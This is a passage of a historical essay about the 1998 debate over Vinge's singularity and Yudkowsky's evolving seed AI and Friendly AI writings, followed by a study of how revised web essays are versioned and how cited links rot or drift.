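A human-level AI on faster hardware would be superhuman in the weak sense, but its imagination and its ability to follow long chains of reasoning would still be limited. It would also have to wait for the results of its experiments. To get beyond that, it would need better ideas about intelligence, and More saw no reason why it should find them easily. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, and they have not made anyone much smarter. A single AI might think faster than a single person, but people can divide a problem among many researchers. More thought the step to superintelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

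Max More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He expected superintelligence to change the world gradually even if it arrived suddenly, because it would need money, equipment and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before reorganising enough to show a gain in productivity.

Vinge remarked that most people he had met found it harder to believe in human-level machines than in the step beyond them. He described a future in which machines never reach human level, rather than arguing that More was wrong about the step beyond. In that future, software follows a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which its effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Each doubling of hardware performance then adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips produces only steady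 progress in what they can do. Vinge said he was not claiming the rule was true, but he suggested how to tell whether the world was heading that way. If programmers went on engineering software piece by piece, he would bet on the Counterpoint, but if the most powerful systems came to behave more like animals, the singularity was probably on its way.

### "Singularity Analysis"

Yudkowsky called More's objection the best anyone had raised. His own comment was limited to 1,500 words, so he answered More in "Singularity Analysis", which is 65 kilobytes long, or very roughly 11,000 words. When he announced it, he said which parts answered which commenters.

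The page survives in a copy on another site, as its copying notice allows. In it, Yudkowsky describes an AI's progress with three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the amount of computing the AI can use, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence depends on both, but it also raises efficiency, because a smarter AI can write better code for itself. Power stays the same, or has a fixed maximum, until new hardware appears or the AI becomes smart enough to improve hardware.

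Yudkowsky put no numbers into the model, but simple ones show how it behaves. Suppose each unit of intelligence that the AI gains lets it improve its code enough to gain another *r* units. If *r* is less than 1, a first gain of one unit eventually becomes

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*) units.

With *r* at 0.5 the total is two units, and with *r* at 0.9 it is ten. The AI then stops improving, at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains do not shrink. He called the point where this begins the Transcend Point, and the later point where the AI can also increase its power the Singularity Point. In practice *r* would change as the AI grew smarter, so the AI could improve quickly, stall, and improve again after somebody gave it a faster computer.

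Yudkowsky identified bottlenecks by how little efficiency the AI gains from extra intelligence. But *r* depends both on this and on how much intelligence the AI gains from extra efficiency, so an AI could still be improving its code noticeably while slowing to a halt.

Yudkowsky began his answer to More with the term "human-level". An AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and precision, and together these would put it well beyond human. He imagined Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue built into his mind. Kasparov could wonder how to place a queen on some square, and Deep Blue would check a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI could likewise have a module for perceiving code directly, as people perceive shapes. Such an AI would be a far better programmer than the people who wrote it, and could reprogram itself.

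He expected the serious bottleneck to come earlier, before the AI understood the overall design of its own program. Until then, it could only tune what it already had. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules but could not program new domains. He thought that once an AI got past this bottleneck, its intelligence would rise sharply and pass human level without stopping.

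He then made a good case for More's side. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that every intelligent system stalls at that level. His own "Algernon's Law" made this seem almost inevitable. He replied that genes, not people, direct the wiring of human brains, so if anything has stalled at the human level, it is the process that builds brains. A machine that rewrites its own code is a different system, and we can't tell from human history where it would stall.

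That refutes More's comparison with cognitive scientists, who have not been able to edit their own minds, but it does not show that *r* would be at least 1 for an AI that could. The model gives the condition for a runaway process, and Yudkowsky could only guess whether a real program would meet it. He labelled his guesses as guesses, and twice repeated that More "could be right".

Yudkowsky also conceded the case that matters most to More, in which an AI has only some human abilities but computer speed makes up the difference, so that its overall ability is human. He accepted that such an AI, running on limited hardware, might stay at that level for years, through two or three further doublings of computing power. He thought ten years was the upper limit, but didn't show how he got that figure. So if "human-level" refers to what an AI can achieve overall, he and More disagreed about how long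 the delay would last, and neither had a way to calculate it.

More's doubts about money, equipment and institutions got less attention. Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligence would soon have nanotechnology or something equally fast, and so would not have to wait for human factories. On the list he said he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and relied on Drexler on the subject. Drexler had not sent Hanson a comment.

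Elsewhere on the page, Yudkowsky defended unknowability against Damien Sullivan, who had argued that people can in principle follow any computation, given enough time and paper. Yudkowsky answered with a process that needs a machine of at least 10¹⁸ states. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses could work through it one step at a time but could never hold all of it in mind at once, and he did not count working step by step as understanding. This is a good reply to Sullivan, but Yudkowsky doubted that the singularity would really involve information on that scale, and he was inclined to bet that whatever people could observe of it would follow a few simple rules. By the end he had limited his claim mainly to the inner workings of superintelligent minds, a position fairly close to where Vinge and Hanson had ended up. The section's title may also have changed, since he announced it as "Unknowability" but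 the surviving copy calls it "Unpredictability".

Yudkowsky disagreed much more sharply with Bostrom about values. He listed 16 possible reasons why human life might continue beside superintelligence, including that our world is a simulation. He put last the idea that such minds might keep arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that people had programmed. He rated this "very slightly plausible" and warned that nobody must try it. He still expected smarter minds to replace such goals with ones they could justify, and now gave an 85 per cent chance that this was certain beyond some level of intelligence. Bostrom would have wanted to know why a mind should drop a goal just because it had no deeper justification. Yudkowsky's answer was that questions of morality are questions of truth, but that is the point in dispute.

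### Vinge's singularity or Earth's

Hanson had chosen a single text to give the discussion a fixed target, but on 11 September he complained that this was not working. He wrote that lots of people saw "big fast change coming" but disagreed about what it was and why they expected it, so no single view got enough scrutiny. He wanted to return to Vinge's analysis and supposed that he ought to stop answering Yudkowsky.

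Yudkowsky replied that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate, because without a particular design to examine, nobody could test the claim that smarter minds would create still smarter ones. He proposed debating factual questions instead, such as how long Moore's law would last, how a self-improving AI would develop and how society would react.

Hanson answered that he wanted Vinge to defend his own claims. If Vinge could not or would not, Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis. In a second message that day, Yudkowsky objected that Vinge was busy and that a supporter's analysis ought to count as well. He thought Hanson was discussing a concept in Vinge's mind, while he himself was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", a real event that happens to civilisations and that Vinge had noticed.

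Yudkowsky was right that the future does not depend on what Vinge meant, but Hanson's worry was about method. If supporters can move from one version of the singularity to another, no objection ever has to count against the singularity itself. Yudkowsky's own position illustrates the problem. He argued that most flaws in Vinge's version would also be flaws in his, and perhaps the reverse. But he also said that his whole description of a self-improving AI would be irrelevant if the singularity came about through changes to human brains. A critic could then refute the AI version completely without affecting the other routes.

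On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge reduced his claim to two propositions:

1. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years.
2. Its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Neither proposition specifies how fast the change would be. Vinge distinguished between a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity at all, and left all three open. He called it foolish to bet, but ranked his expectations. A very hard takeoff from a network of many small processors came first. No singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software, came second. The amplification of human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and machines into a global organism.

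Hanson gave up about half an hour later. "O.K. Uncle," he began, and admitted he had been wrong to expect a concept specific enough to hold everyone's attention. As far as he could now tell, Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and had dramatic opinions about timing that he would not defend. This was a little unfair, because Vinge had given an argument about speed in his replies, the one about simulations. But Vinge's message addressed neither of Hanson's objections to that argument, and he still thought a hard takeoff was most likely.

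List member Michael Lorrey then proposed that the singularity is a horizon, which recedes as people become smarter and so is never reached. Vinge agreed that it might look that way to someone becoming superhuman. He kept the term "singularity" because "horizon" suggests that the same person travels towards it throughout. He pointed out that an embryo grows continuously into a child, yet the change is too large to describe as the embryo seeing further.

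By this time the participants were joking about their differences. Yudkowsky retold the debate in the style of the King James Bible, with each expert seeing the singularity in terms of his own field and trusting that field above all others. In the last message Hanson selected, Mitchell Porter said he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin.

When Chislenko advertised the published discussion in November, he asked whether the world's development would reach "an infinite speed around 2030" or merely outrun human comprehension. Vinge had repeatedly said in his replies that he did not mean that anything would become infinite.

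### The 2013 reprint

Fifteen years later, More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted part of the discussion as a chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader*, placed shortly after Vinge's own essay. Its eight contributors are Brin, Broderick, Bostrom, Chislenko, Hanson, More, Nielsen and Anders Sandberg. The chapter omits Benford, Peter McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. The editors may have left out Benford, McCluskey and Porter because they had written only a few paragraphs each, but Yudkowsky's comment was full-length. He was the only commenter who had called the singularity both inevitable and good. Sullivan's comment began as a list message against Yudkowsky's views, so the chapter omits both sides of that argument.

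The chapter appears to consist of opening statements without the exchanges that followed. A library record for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (pp. 395–418) credits the eight commenters but not Vinge, Finney or Lorrey. Finney and Lorrey had contributed only on the list. The abstract also mentions only comments. On the web, a reader could go from More's objection to Vinge's reply and then to the list messages. Sandberg's argument about how quickly new technologies spread relied on a linked graph from *Forbes*. For print, the editors would have had to reprint the graph, replace it with a reference or cut it.

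The reprint gave eight comments a version of record, but under a misleading date. Chislenko, for example, died in 2000, so he must have written his comment by then. The abstract of *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reproduced in Stafforini's bibliography consists mostly of unattributed sentences from five of the 1998 comments. One is Broderick's statement that scientists expected the singularity "around 2050, or maybe as early as 2020". The earlier date was 22 years away in 1998 and seven years away when the book came out.

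## "Coding a Transhuman AI" and the numbering of essays like software (1998–2001)

"Singularity Analysis", Yudkowsky's answer to More, drew on his longer text "Coding a Transhuman AI", about how to program an AI that improves itself. He had released that text as a temporary version and promised to announce the completed one separately. Over nearly three years he rewrote it, doubled the length of the rewrite, added a part longer than all the rest, and split the result in two. He numbered the versions like software releases.

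### A program that understands programs

Yudkowsky credited More's objection with prompting the text. He tried to specify every principle that would affect a self-improving AI's progress, and at about three in the morning decided they needed their own page. His alternative titles included "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps".

The AI in the text, which Yudkowsky named Elisson, is a seed AI. It starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign its own program, then use its improved intelligence to redesign it again. Yudkowsky wanted people to build it from "domdules", or domain modules, each covering one subject. He did not expect a few simple principles and a lot of hardware to produce it.

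Yudkowsky later summarised the idea in "The Plan to Singularity". A domdule enables the AI to represent, notice, understand and invent things in its subject. A domdule for cash-flow analysis, one of his examples, might contain data structures for payments and balances (represent) and small routines that spot simple facts, such as a late payment (notice). It would connect those facts to the AI's goals (understand), and it could design a payment schedule to achieve a goal, such as avoiding an overdraft (invent).

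The most important domdule for self-improvement is the one for perceiving code, which Yudkowsky also described in "Singularity Analysis". He compared a human programmer, who has no such module, to a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel. He credited the vision researcher David Marr with anticipating domdules. Marr had described how a program can turn a flat image into a three-dimensional model through intermediate stages, which he called a "2 1/2-D" world. When a reader asked about this in June 1999, Yudkowsky replied that the AI needed "2.5D code".

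This design would give an AI a head start at programming, the one skill it needs to improve itself. It leaves open how the AI would master a subject that has no domdule. In "The Plan to Singularity", Yudkowsky postponed that problem. Programmers would first build Chrystalyn, a simpler system that could not learn new subjects independently, so people would have to write its domdules by hand. He admitted that Chrystalyn was only an idea and that turning it into a design would take at least a month of thought. He said the same of Elisson, which he had been describing for more than a year.

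### "No Asimov Laws"

Yudkowsky changed his mind most about goals. The last item in the 1998 table of contents is "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", a reference to the rules that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must obey. The directive for programmers is to "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." The AI would have an "Interim Goal System" instead of a built-in purpose, and it would check the justification for each of its goals.

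Four days after the announcement, Broderick (1998) called this instruction "really silly" in *AI Prime Directive* and said it showed a "touching faith in human powers of understanding and consistency". He asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that it would be suicidal to conclude that programmers may put in all the coercions they want.

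Michael Lorrey proposed a single rule, that the AI should work out which choice best serves its own long-term rational self-interest. Yudkowsky called this "Exactly wrong". He considered a rule a coercion if the AI could not have thought of it on its own, using only pure logic. In a second reply that day, he told Lorrey that nobody is supposed to "tell" the AI anything. He did not settle Broderick's question, because a programmer applying the test has to know what a mind using pure logic would conclude.

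In February 1999, *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described two imagined AIs that differ only in their goals. One, which Yudkowsky attributed to Bostrom, starts with the goal of maximising joy, with no justification for it and no mechanism that would demand one. The other has the Interim Goal System. The following month Yudkowsky quoted from a section of "Coding a Transhuman AI" that he had not yet published, so his opponents in the thread could read only the paragraphs he chose. He now thought that an AI, though much more trustworthy than a human, would still make mistakes and need precautions. Programmers could supply these as knowledge, for example that a human needs to look over any tampering with the goal system. This let him add safety measures without giving the AI commands.

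In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained how programmers should make an AI benevolent. He defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AIs advanced enough to make real-world plans. He distinguished supergoals, which an AI pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which it pursues only because they lead to something else. He wanted to prevent failures such as a "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal overrides a supergoal. For example, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn all the matter in the universe into computers.

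In 1998 Yudkowsky thought that a programmer who gave an AI human welfare as a basic goal would be coercing it. In 2001 he listed "programmer-affirmed supergoals" among the contents of his new work. He had acknowledged the change in a revised edition of another page, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), where he recalled once being sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical. He still thought that was probably true, but did not know whether such ethics would amount to kindness and love.

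Yudkowsky kept some of the old view. He ruled out designs that rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail in the long term, and he assumed that nobody could constrain it by force. He also described a "truly perfect" Friendly AI, which would take the friendly action even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. The AI would still correct its makers, but it would now start from what they intended.

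To show how an AI might settle a moral dispute, Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. He conceded that he could not think of an interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in such terms. The example avoids the hard case, in which the factions agree on the facts but want different things.

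### Releases, alphas and editions

A version number usually has two or three parts separated by dots. Programmers raise the first after a major rewrite, the second when they add features and the third when they fix bugs. A number below 1 means the program is unfinished, and the letter *a*, for alpha, marks an early version for testers. A change list shows users what is different in each release.

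The 1998 announcement of "Coding a Transhuman AI" did not include a version number, though Yudkowsky later called the old text 1.0. He announced version 2.0a on 18 May 2000, writing, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He explained in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that the paper covered how to build a general intelligence and the special problems of one that can rewrite its own source code.

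Version 1 had grown from 210K to 343K by July 1999, but version 2 was only 180K, so Yudkowsky had evidently done much more than correct the old text. He called the finished sections complete and expected to extend the paper considerably. By April 2001 it had doubled to 360K, not counting a new part on Friendly AI, but its version number still began with 2.

Yudkowsky also issued some documents in more than one edition. "The Plan to Singularity" came in a "monolithic" edition, one long page for reading straight through or saving to disk, and a "polylithic" edition of many linked pages for browsing. He produced the document with html2html, a Python script he had written. A script like this can generate both editions from one source, so the author only has to make each correction once.

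### A plan with an obsolescence notice

Yudkowsky announced "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000, with a target date of 2010 for the singularity. He chose that date because he expected nanotechnology at about the same time and feared that a war fought with it could wipe out humanity. To reach the singularity first, he argued, people would need an entire AI industry, because a mind is too complex for any one project "with a realistic level of funding".

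Volunteers would write the basic AI software and publish its source code. Companies would adopt it because it made ordinary programming cheaper, and their improvements would bring a seed AI closer. Yudkowsky guessed that $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep the work going for at least three years.

Two days later the document had reached version 1.0.2. Yudkowsky had removed a stray "a" and the "Draft Edition" notices, which he had forgotten to delete. Small repairs like these normally change the third number of a version.

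By version 1.0.10, last modified on 25 April 2001, he had made a much more important change, adding a notice at the top that much of the plan had become obsolete since the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not currently plan to publish its source code as it worked, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. The sections on how to found an institute were out of date because it now existed. A better understanding of seed AI, set out in "Coding a Transhuman AI 2", might make it possible to build one with fewer resources, he explained. If the problem proved harder than that, the old strategy would still serve as a fallback.

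The notice is good because Yudkowsky specified what had changed and why, where to read more, and when the old text would still apply. It appears before the plan itself, whereas Bostrom put his corrections in postscripts at the end of his paper. But Yudkowsky left most of the body unchanged, so the document still contains the argument that a single project cannot build a mind. In the section on starting the institute, he added only "It's been initiated."

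He drew less attention to an earlier change of plan. In *>H: The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) hoped that people everywhere would donate their computers' spare capacity to a charity one day each month, and that the institute would use one of those days to run its AI. He wrote this in October 1999. In the surviving edition of the plan, he mentions in passing that he has abandoned the idea of running the final program across the internet, mainly because it could provoke public or government opposition.

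Readers could not tell from the version number how much the text had changed. Yudkowsky moved from roughly 1.0.1 to 1.0.2 to fix a sentence, and somewhere between 1.0.2 and 1.0.10 he withdrew his central strategy.

### The history of "Creating Friendly AI"

In September 2000 Yudkowsky interrupted "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write what he expected to be a small subpaper. On 18 April, Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that the subpaper had reached 740K, more than twice the length of the rest of the document. He was circulating it for comments before an official launch. A month later he split the document into "General Intelligence and Seed AI", on how to build a mind, and "Creating Friendly AI", on its goals. The first continued the old version numbering and soon reached 2.3, while the second had its own numbering.

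Yudkowsky printed that series at the end of "Creating Friendly AI", with dates and sizes:

| Version | Date in 2001 | Size | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 January | 187K | Unfinished section placed online |
| 0.3 | 14 February | 363K | Large additions |
| 0.4 | 21 March | 437K | Section on seed AI goal systems finished |
| 0.9a | 9 April | 744K | Very large additions |
| 0.9 | 18 April | 748K | Circulated for open commentary |
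| 0.9.01 | 24 April | Not given | Printable version and small fixes |
| 0.9.02 | 18 May | 782K | Original document split in two |
| 0.9.03 | 7 June | 822K | Introduction to goal systems given its own page |
| 0.9.04 | 10 June | 860K | Sections moved and renamed |
| 0.9.05 | 12 June | 909K | Material added to three sections |
| 1.0 | 15 June | 909K | Official launch |

The text grew by 161K between 0.9 and 0.9.05, nearly the length of "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a", although the version numbers look like those of a minor repair. Its size did not change between 0.9.05 and 1.0. In April, the Foresight Institute's *Friendly AI now open for commentary* had given mid-June as the tentative launch date. Version 1.0 therefore marked the launch, and readers of 0.9.05 had most or all of the same text three days earlier.

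The list is still much more informative than a "revised" date. Readers can see that the work more than doubled in size between February and June, and that Yudkowsky never uploaded 0.9.03 or 0.9.04. He recorded additions, moves and some new headings, but not which claims had changed. The section called "Causal rewrite semantics" in the April contents is "Causal Validity Semantics" in the surviving edition. The list doesn't record the new name, so readers have to compare the texts to find out whether the idea changed as well.

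Two readers should also be able to use a version number to check whether they have the same text, provided the author raises the number after every change. A date works for this only if the author never publishes two versions on one day. *The Singularitarian Principles* is numbered 1.0.2 and dated 1 January 2000, followed by a separate line, "Revised 04/19/2001". The revision came a day after the Friendly AI announcement and includes remarks on that work, but the text still refers to the creation of the Singularity Institute as a future event, although the institute was by then nine months old. Readers can tell that the page labelled 1.0.2 has changed only from the second date.

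Even "Creating Friendly AI 1.0" exists in more than one form. The PDF is dated 15 June 2001, but it carries the institute's later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and cites a 2002 paper and a web page accessed in November 2012. The institute may have changed only the layout and references, but readers cannot tell from the version number alone.

Section numbers changed too. The section on regulation is 4.4.2.1 in the April 2001 contents and 6.2.1 in the PDF. In May 2003 the critic Bill Hibbard, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted in his reply, cited a passage on regulation as 4.2.1, which in the PDF is a section on pain and pleasure. Hibbard's number fits the April scheme without its first 4, which Yudkowsky would no longer have needed once "Friendly AI" stopped being part four of a larger work.

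### Criticising a text that keeps changing

Early publication let people use "Coding a Transhuman AI" in the Vinge discussion, and within four days Broderick was attacking an instruction that Yudkowsky later gave up. They would have waited a long time for the finished page, because ten months later Yudkowsky was still sending readers to an address containing the word "temp". Comments also shaped his later work. He based the list of common questions in "Creating Friendly AI" on questions people had asked on mailing lists over the years.

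This arrangement put critics at a disadvantage, because anyone who worked through all 343K in the summer of 1999 was studying a text that Yudkowsky would replace the next May. He had also moved on to other work. When Emlyn O'Regan asked that June whether Yudkowsky had started building the AI, he answered that he was designing a new programming language, because he first needed more powerful hardware and programmers who could write a new kind of software.

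The size of the texts made criticism even harder. On 30 April 2001 Eugene Leitl argued that AIs under evolutionary pressure would have their own agendas, and Yudkowsky began his reply with three links into "Friendly AI". Leitl had to find the answer in that work, which was about 750K long and which Yudkowsky split and renamed 18 days later.

The problem is clearest in an exchange from January 2001. Yudkowsky had told the list that he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. He reasoned that neurons are slow, at about 200 steps a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a fast chip could do in sequence.

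His earlier figure was 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he had expected computers to reach in 2025. The cut lowers it to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, they would reach the new figure 15 to 20 years sooner, between 2005 and 2010. Because so much depended on the new estimate, list member Samantha Atkins reasonably asked for a write-up, evidence and some peer review.

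Yudkowsky told her that she could write up the argument herself and send it to her "local journal". He said he was not making a career out of it and only had to pick the best available argument for his best guess. He gave no calculation for the size of the cut. He had said that he thought he knew how to build the AI, but had not claimed to have written the design down. For proof of progress, he told her to compare version 2 of "Coding a Transhuman AI" with version 1.0, or a newer section of version 2.2, "Time and Linearity", with the sections before it.

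Atkins could have learned from that comparison that his ideas had become more detailed, but not whether they would work, because he was relying on a design he had not yet written. A critic of the published version could always be told that the next one would be better, and neither side could prove its case until that version appeared.

Yudkowsky later wrote up his theory of intelligence for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. The paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), divides the mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Its title page has no version number.

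## Citing pages that change or disappear

A reference to a web page identifies an address, not a fixed text like a journal article. What readers find there years later depends on how the author revised the page and whether anyone kept a copy. Singularity essayists revised their pages in several ways, some of which help later readers much more than others.

| Way of revising | Example | What a later reader can recover |
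|---|---|---|
| Silent revision | Hanson's "The Great Filter" | The latest text, and passages that people quoted on the Extropians list in 1996 |
| "First version" and "revised" dates | Hanson's growth paper | The latest text, two dates, and older forecasts in a list message and index abstracts |
| Version number alone | Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" | One late version, and the fact that there were others |
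| Version numbers with a change list | Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" | The launch text, and the dates, sizes and main additions of earlier versions, but not their wording |
| Notice at the top | Yudkowsky's "The Plan to Singularity" | Most of the original plan, and what he had given up by April 2001 |
| Dated postscripts | Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?" from October 1998 | The body as it stood that month, and each later addition with its date |
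| Fixed collection | The discussion of Vinge's singularity | The comments, Vinge's replies and 15 list messages, with the rest in the list archive |

Dated postscripts are the best way to keep correcting a paper that others cite, because readers can stop at the date that interests them. But readers have to trust that the author didn't change the body, since nothing on the page proves it.

A version number identifies the text a scholar cited, but readers may no longer be able to find that text. A scholar could have cited version 2.2 of "Coding a Transhuman AI", but once Yudkowsky replaced it with 2.3, only readers who found a saved copy could have checked the citation. The physics preprint server arXiv avoided this problem by keeping every numbered version.

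The fixed collection is the easiest to cite, but Hanson could fix it only because the discussion was over.

### One paper, three years

People cite Bostrom's paper on superintelligence under three different years, 1997, 1998 and 2006. The Future of Humanity Institute, his research group at Oxford, used 1998 in a listing posted in December 2015. The listing names the *International Journal of Futures Studies* but gives the address of Bostrom's personal web page, without a version or an access date. That page includes postscripts from 2000, 2005 and 2008, all written after the cited publication year.

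Stafforini's online bibliography dates the Bostrom paper to 2006. Under that date, the abstract's "next century" seems to mean the twenty-second.

The year alone is also not enough to identify which version of the text is being quoted. Someone who quotes Bostrom's remark that superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50 per cent likely, and cites the paper as 1998, dates the remark ten years too early. Readers can catch that mistake because the remark is in a postscript with its own date. If someone cited a sentence from the October 1998 rewriting as 1997, readers could catch the mistake only by finding the copy of Version 1.1.

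Bostrom's own references in that version are no easier to follow. He quotes a long passage from "Moravec 1997", but his list gives no title for that work or for those he mentions by de Garis and by Hameroff and Penrose. Readers must rely entirely on the web addresses to find these works, and if an address fails, they have to guess which text he meant.

Many style guides ask for an access date, the day on which the citing author read the page. A later reader can use it to look for the right version of the page, but it doesn't supply the text. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), for example, the US Supreme Court cited the website of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting for the number of its stations and affiliates. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig (2014) reported in *Perma* that the number on the website no longer matched the one in the opinion. The corporation updates its figure without dating the change,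 so nobody can tell from the page whether the number was different when the Court cited it.

Printed text can be changed after publication only in theory. Zittrain and colleagues observed that changing a story in a printed newspaper would mean tracking down every copy of that edition, whereas changing it online is trivial.

### Addresses that moved

Personal pages tend to move when their authors change institutions or internet providers. Hanson's moved from Berkeley to George Mason University, and Yudkowsky's from the provider Tezcat to Pobox. Citations printed before these moves gave addresses that the authors no longer used.

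Yudkowsky used a forwarding address as a partial remedy. In June 1999 list member Emlyn O'Regan asked whether "Coding a Transhuman AI" had a more correct address than the one he had found, which looked odd to him. Yudkowsky answered that the "correct" one forwarded to it. An author can move a page without breaking references to its forwarding address, because he only has to change where that address points. But a browser usually displays the destination address, which seems to be the one O'Regan had copied. A reference that uses the destination address will break the next time the page moves.

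Journals solve this problem with Digital Object Identifiers, permanent codes that publishers redirect whenever an article moves. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) pointed out that publishers maintain these codes because they want people to use their collections. Most website owners have no similar reason to care about links from scholarly papers. Hanson and Bostrom did want readers, however, and have kept their papers online for more than 25 years.

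Institutions are not always more careful. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia first published its documents on the United Nations website and moved to its own domain in 2001. When Zittrain and colleagues followed the old links, each led to the tribunal's home page, where readers had to search for the document again.

### How often links fail

Link rot occurs when an address no longer leads to any page. In content drift, the address still works but the page has changed, so readers no longer see the cited content. Jones and colleagues thought drift was more deceptive. Readers who get an error message know that something is missing, but a changed page gives them no warning.

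Researchers usually start by checking the status code, a number that a server sends with every reply. The code 404 means that the server cannot find the page, and 200 means that it has sent one. Checking the code is a quick way to detect link rot, but it misses some changes because a server can also send 200 with an error message, a home page or a rewritten essay.

Zittrain and colleagues collected all 555 web links in Supreme Court opinions, starting with a case from 1996. In June 2013, 353 of the links returned code 200, and research assistants compared each of those pages with the opinion that cited it. Only 277 pages still had the cited material, so half of the Court's links had failed. Of the 76 failures among pages that loaded, 32 were redirects and 29 were disguised error messages. The assistants labelled only five pages as updated.

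The same team reported that only 27 to 34 per cent of the links in three Harvard law journals still led to the cited material. Those figures are probably too low, because the team hand-checked enough links of each status code to get a reliable result for that code, and so gave failed links too much weight. In the *Harvard Law Review* sample, 350 of more than 900 links had returned code 200 (success), compared with about two-thirds of all the links in that journal. Weighting the results by how common each code was, and counting every error code as a failure, gives roughly 38 to 45 per cent.

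Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014) worked on a much larger scale in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, extracting over a million web references from 3.5 million science, technology and medicine articles published from 1997 to 2012. They tested each address and searched web archives for a copy of the page captured within 14 days of the article's publication. An article counted as affected if even one of its web references was dead or had no such copy. By this standard, one in five of all the articles was affected, as were seven in ten of those that cited the web.

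Their counts for the early years include the period when Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing.

| Articles | Number with web references | At least one dead link | At least one reference without a timely capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, 1997 | 1,186 | 43% | 91% |
| arXiv, 2004 | 7,836 | 29% | 63% |
| Elsevier, 1997 | 177 | 80% | 95% |
| Elsevier, 2004 | 4,938 | 57% | 66% |

The last column accounts for almost the whole result. Among the arXiv articles from 1997, 1,076 had a reference without a timely capture, and dead links added only one more article. Klein and colleagues therefore mainly measured gaps in archiving, and some of the pages without a timely capture may never have changed.

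Jones and colleagues used the same references to measure content drift. For each reference, they looked for one capture from before the article was published and one from after. If the two texts scored as identical on four measures of similarity, they assumed that the article's author had seen that text. About 30 per cent of the references met this test. In August 2015 the team compared the captures with the live pages and found that 76 per cent of the 241,091 pages they could compare had changed.

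That seems hard to reconcile with five updated pages out of 353 because the two teams used different tests. Jones and colleagues counted any difference in the text, even one as small as a new menu item. Zittrain's assistants checked whether the cited material was still there, which matters more for most citations. According to *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026), Massicotte and Botter found a figure in between in their 2017 study of doctoral theses at a large university, where about half of the links had drifted and 23 per cent were dead.

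Jones and colleagues also tried a looser standard, a similarity score above 80 out of 100. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the pages cited in 2012 met it, but only about 10 per cent of those that arXiv and Elsevier articles had cited in 1997 did. The looser standard can miss important changes. In the team's example, "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" score 91.8. Bostrom's change from obedience to harmlessness also took only a few words in a long paper.

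Some old pages survive intact. An article from July 1997 cited a table that an astronomer had put on the University of Hawaii's server, and Jones and colleagues found the table unchanged 19 years after its first capture. But the home page of a neutrino observatory had changed beyond recognition within about three months.

Losses increase with age in more recent studies too. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues tested nearly a million pages that the web crawler Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023 a quarter of them were gone, including 38 per cent of those from 2013. The team counted a page as gone only if there were clear signs that it or its server no longer existed, so a page with completely different text still counted as available.

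A study at Old Dominion University examined 27.3 million web addresses that the Internet Archive had captured since 1996. About 65 per cent were dead in 2023, according to the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026). The study found that most addresses die within a few years, though some of the oldest sites are still running.

Automated checks have also become less reliable. In October 2026, Zhang fetched 10,307 addresses for *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026), including 4,795 sources cited for claims that experts had verified. About a fifth of the pages returned with the success code 200 lacked their main content. Many were empty frames that needed a script to fill them, and others were bot tests or disguised error pages. At first, 21.9 per cent of the cited sources appeared to have drifted, but the figure fell to 5.8 per cent after Zhang excluded the unusable replies.

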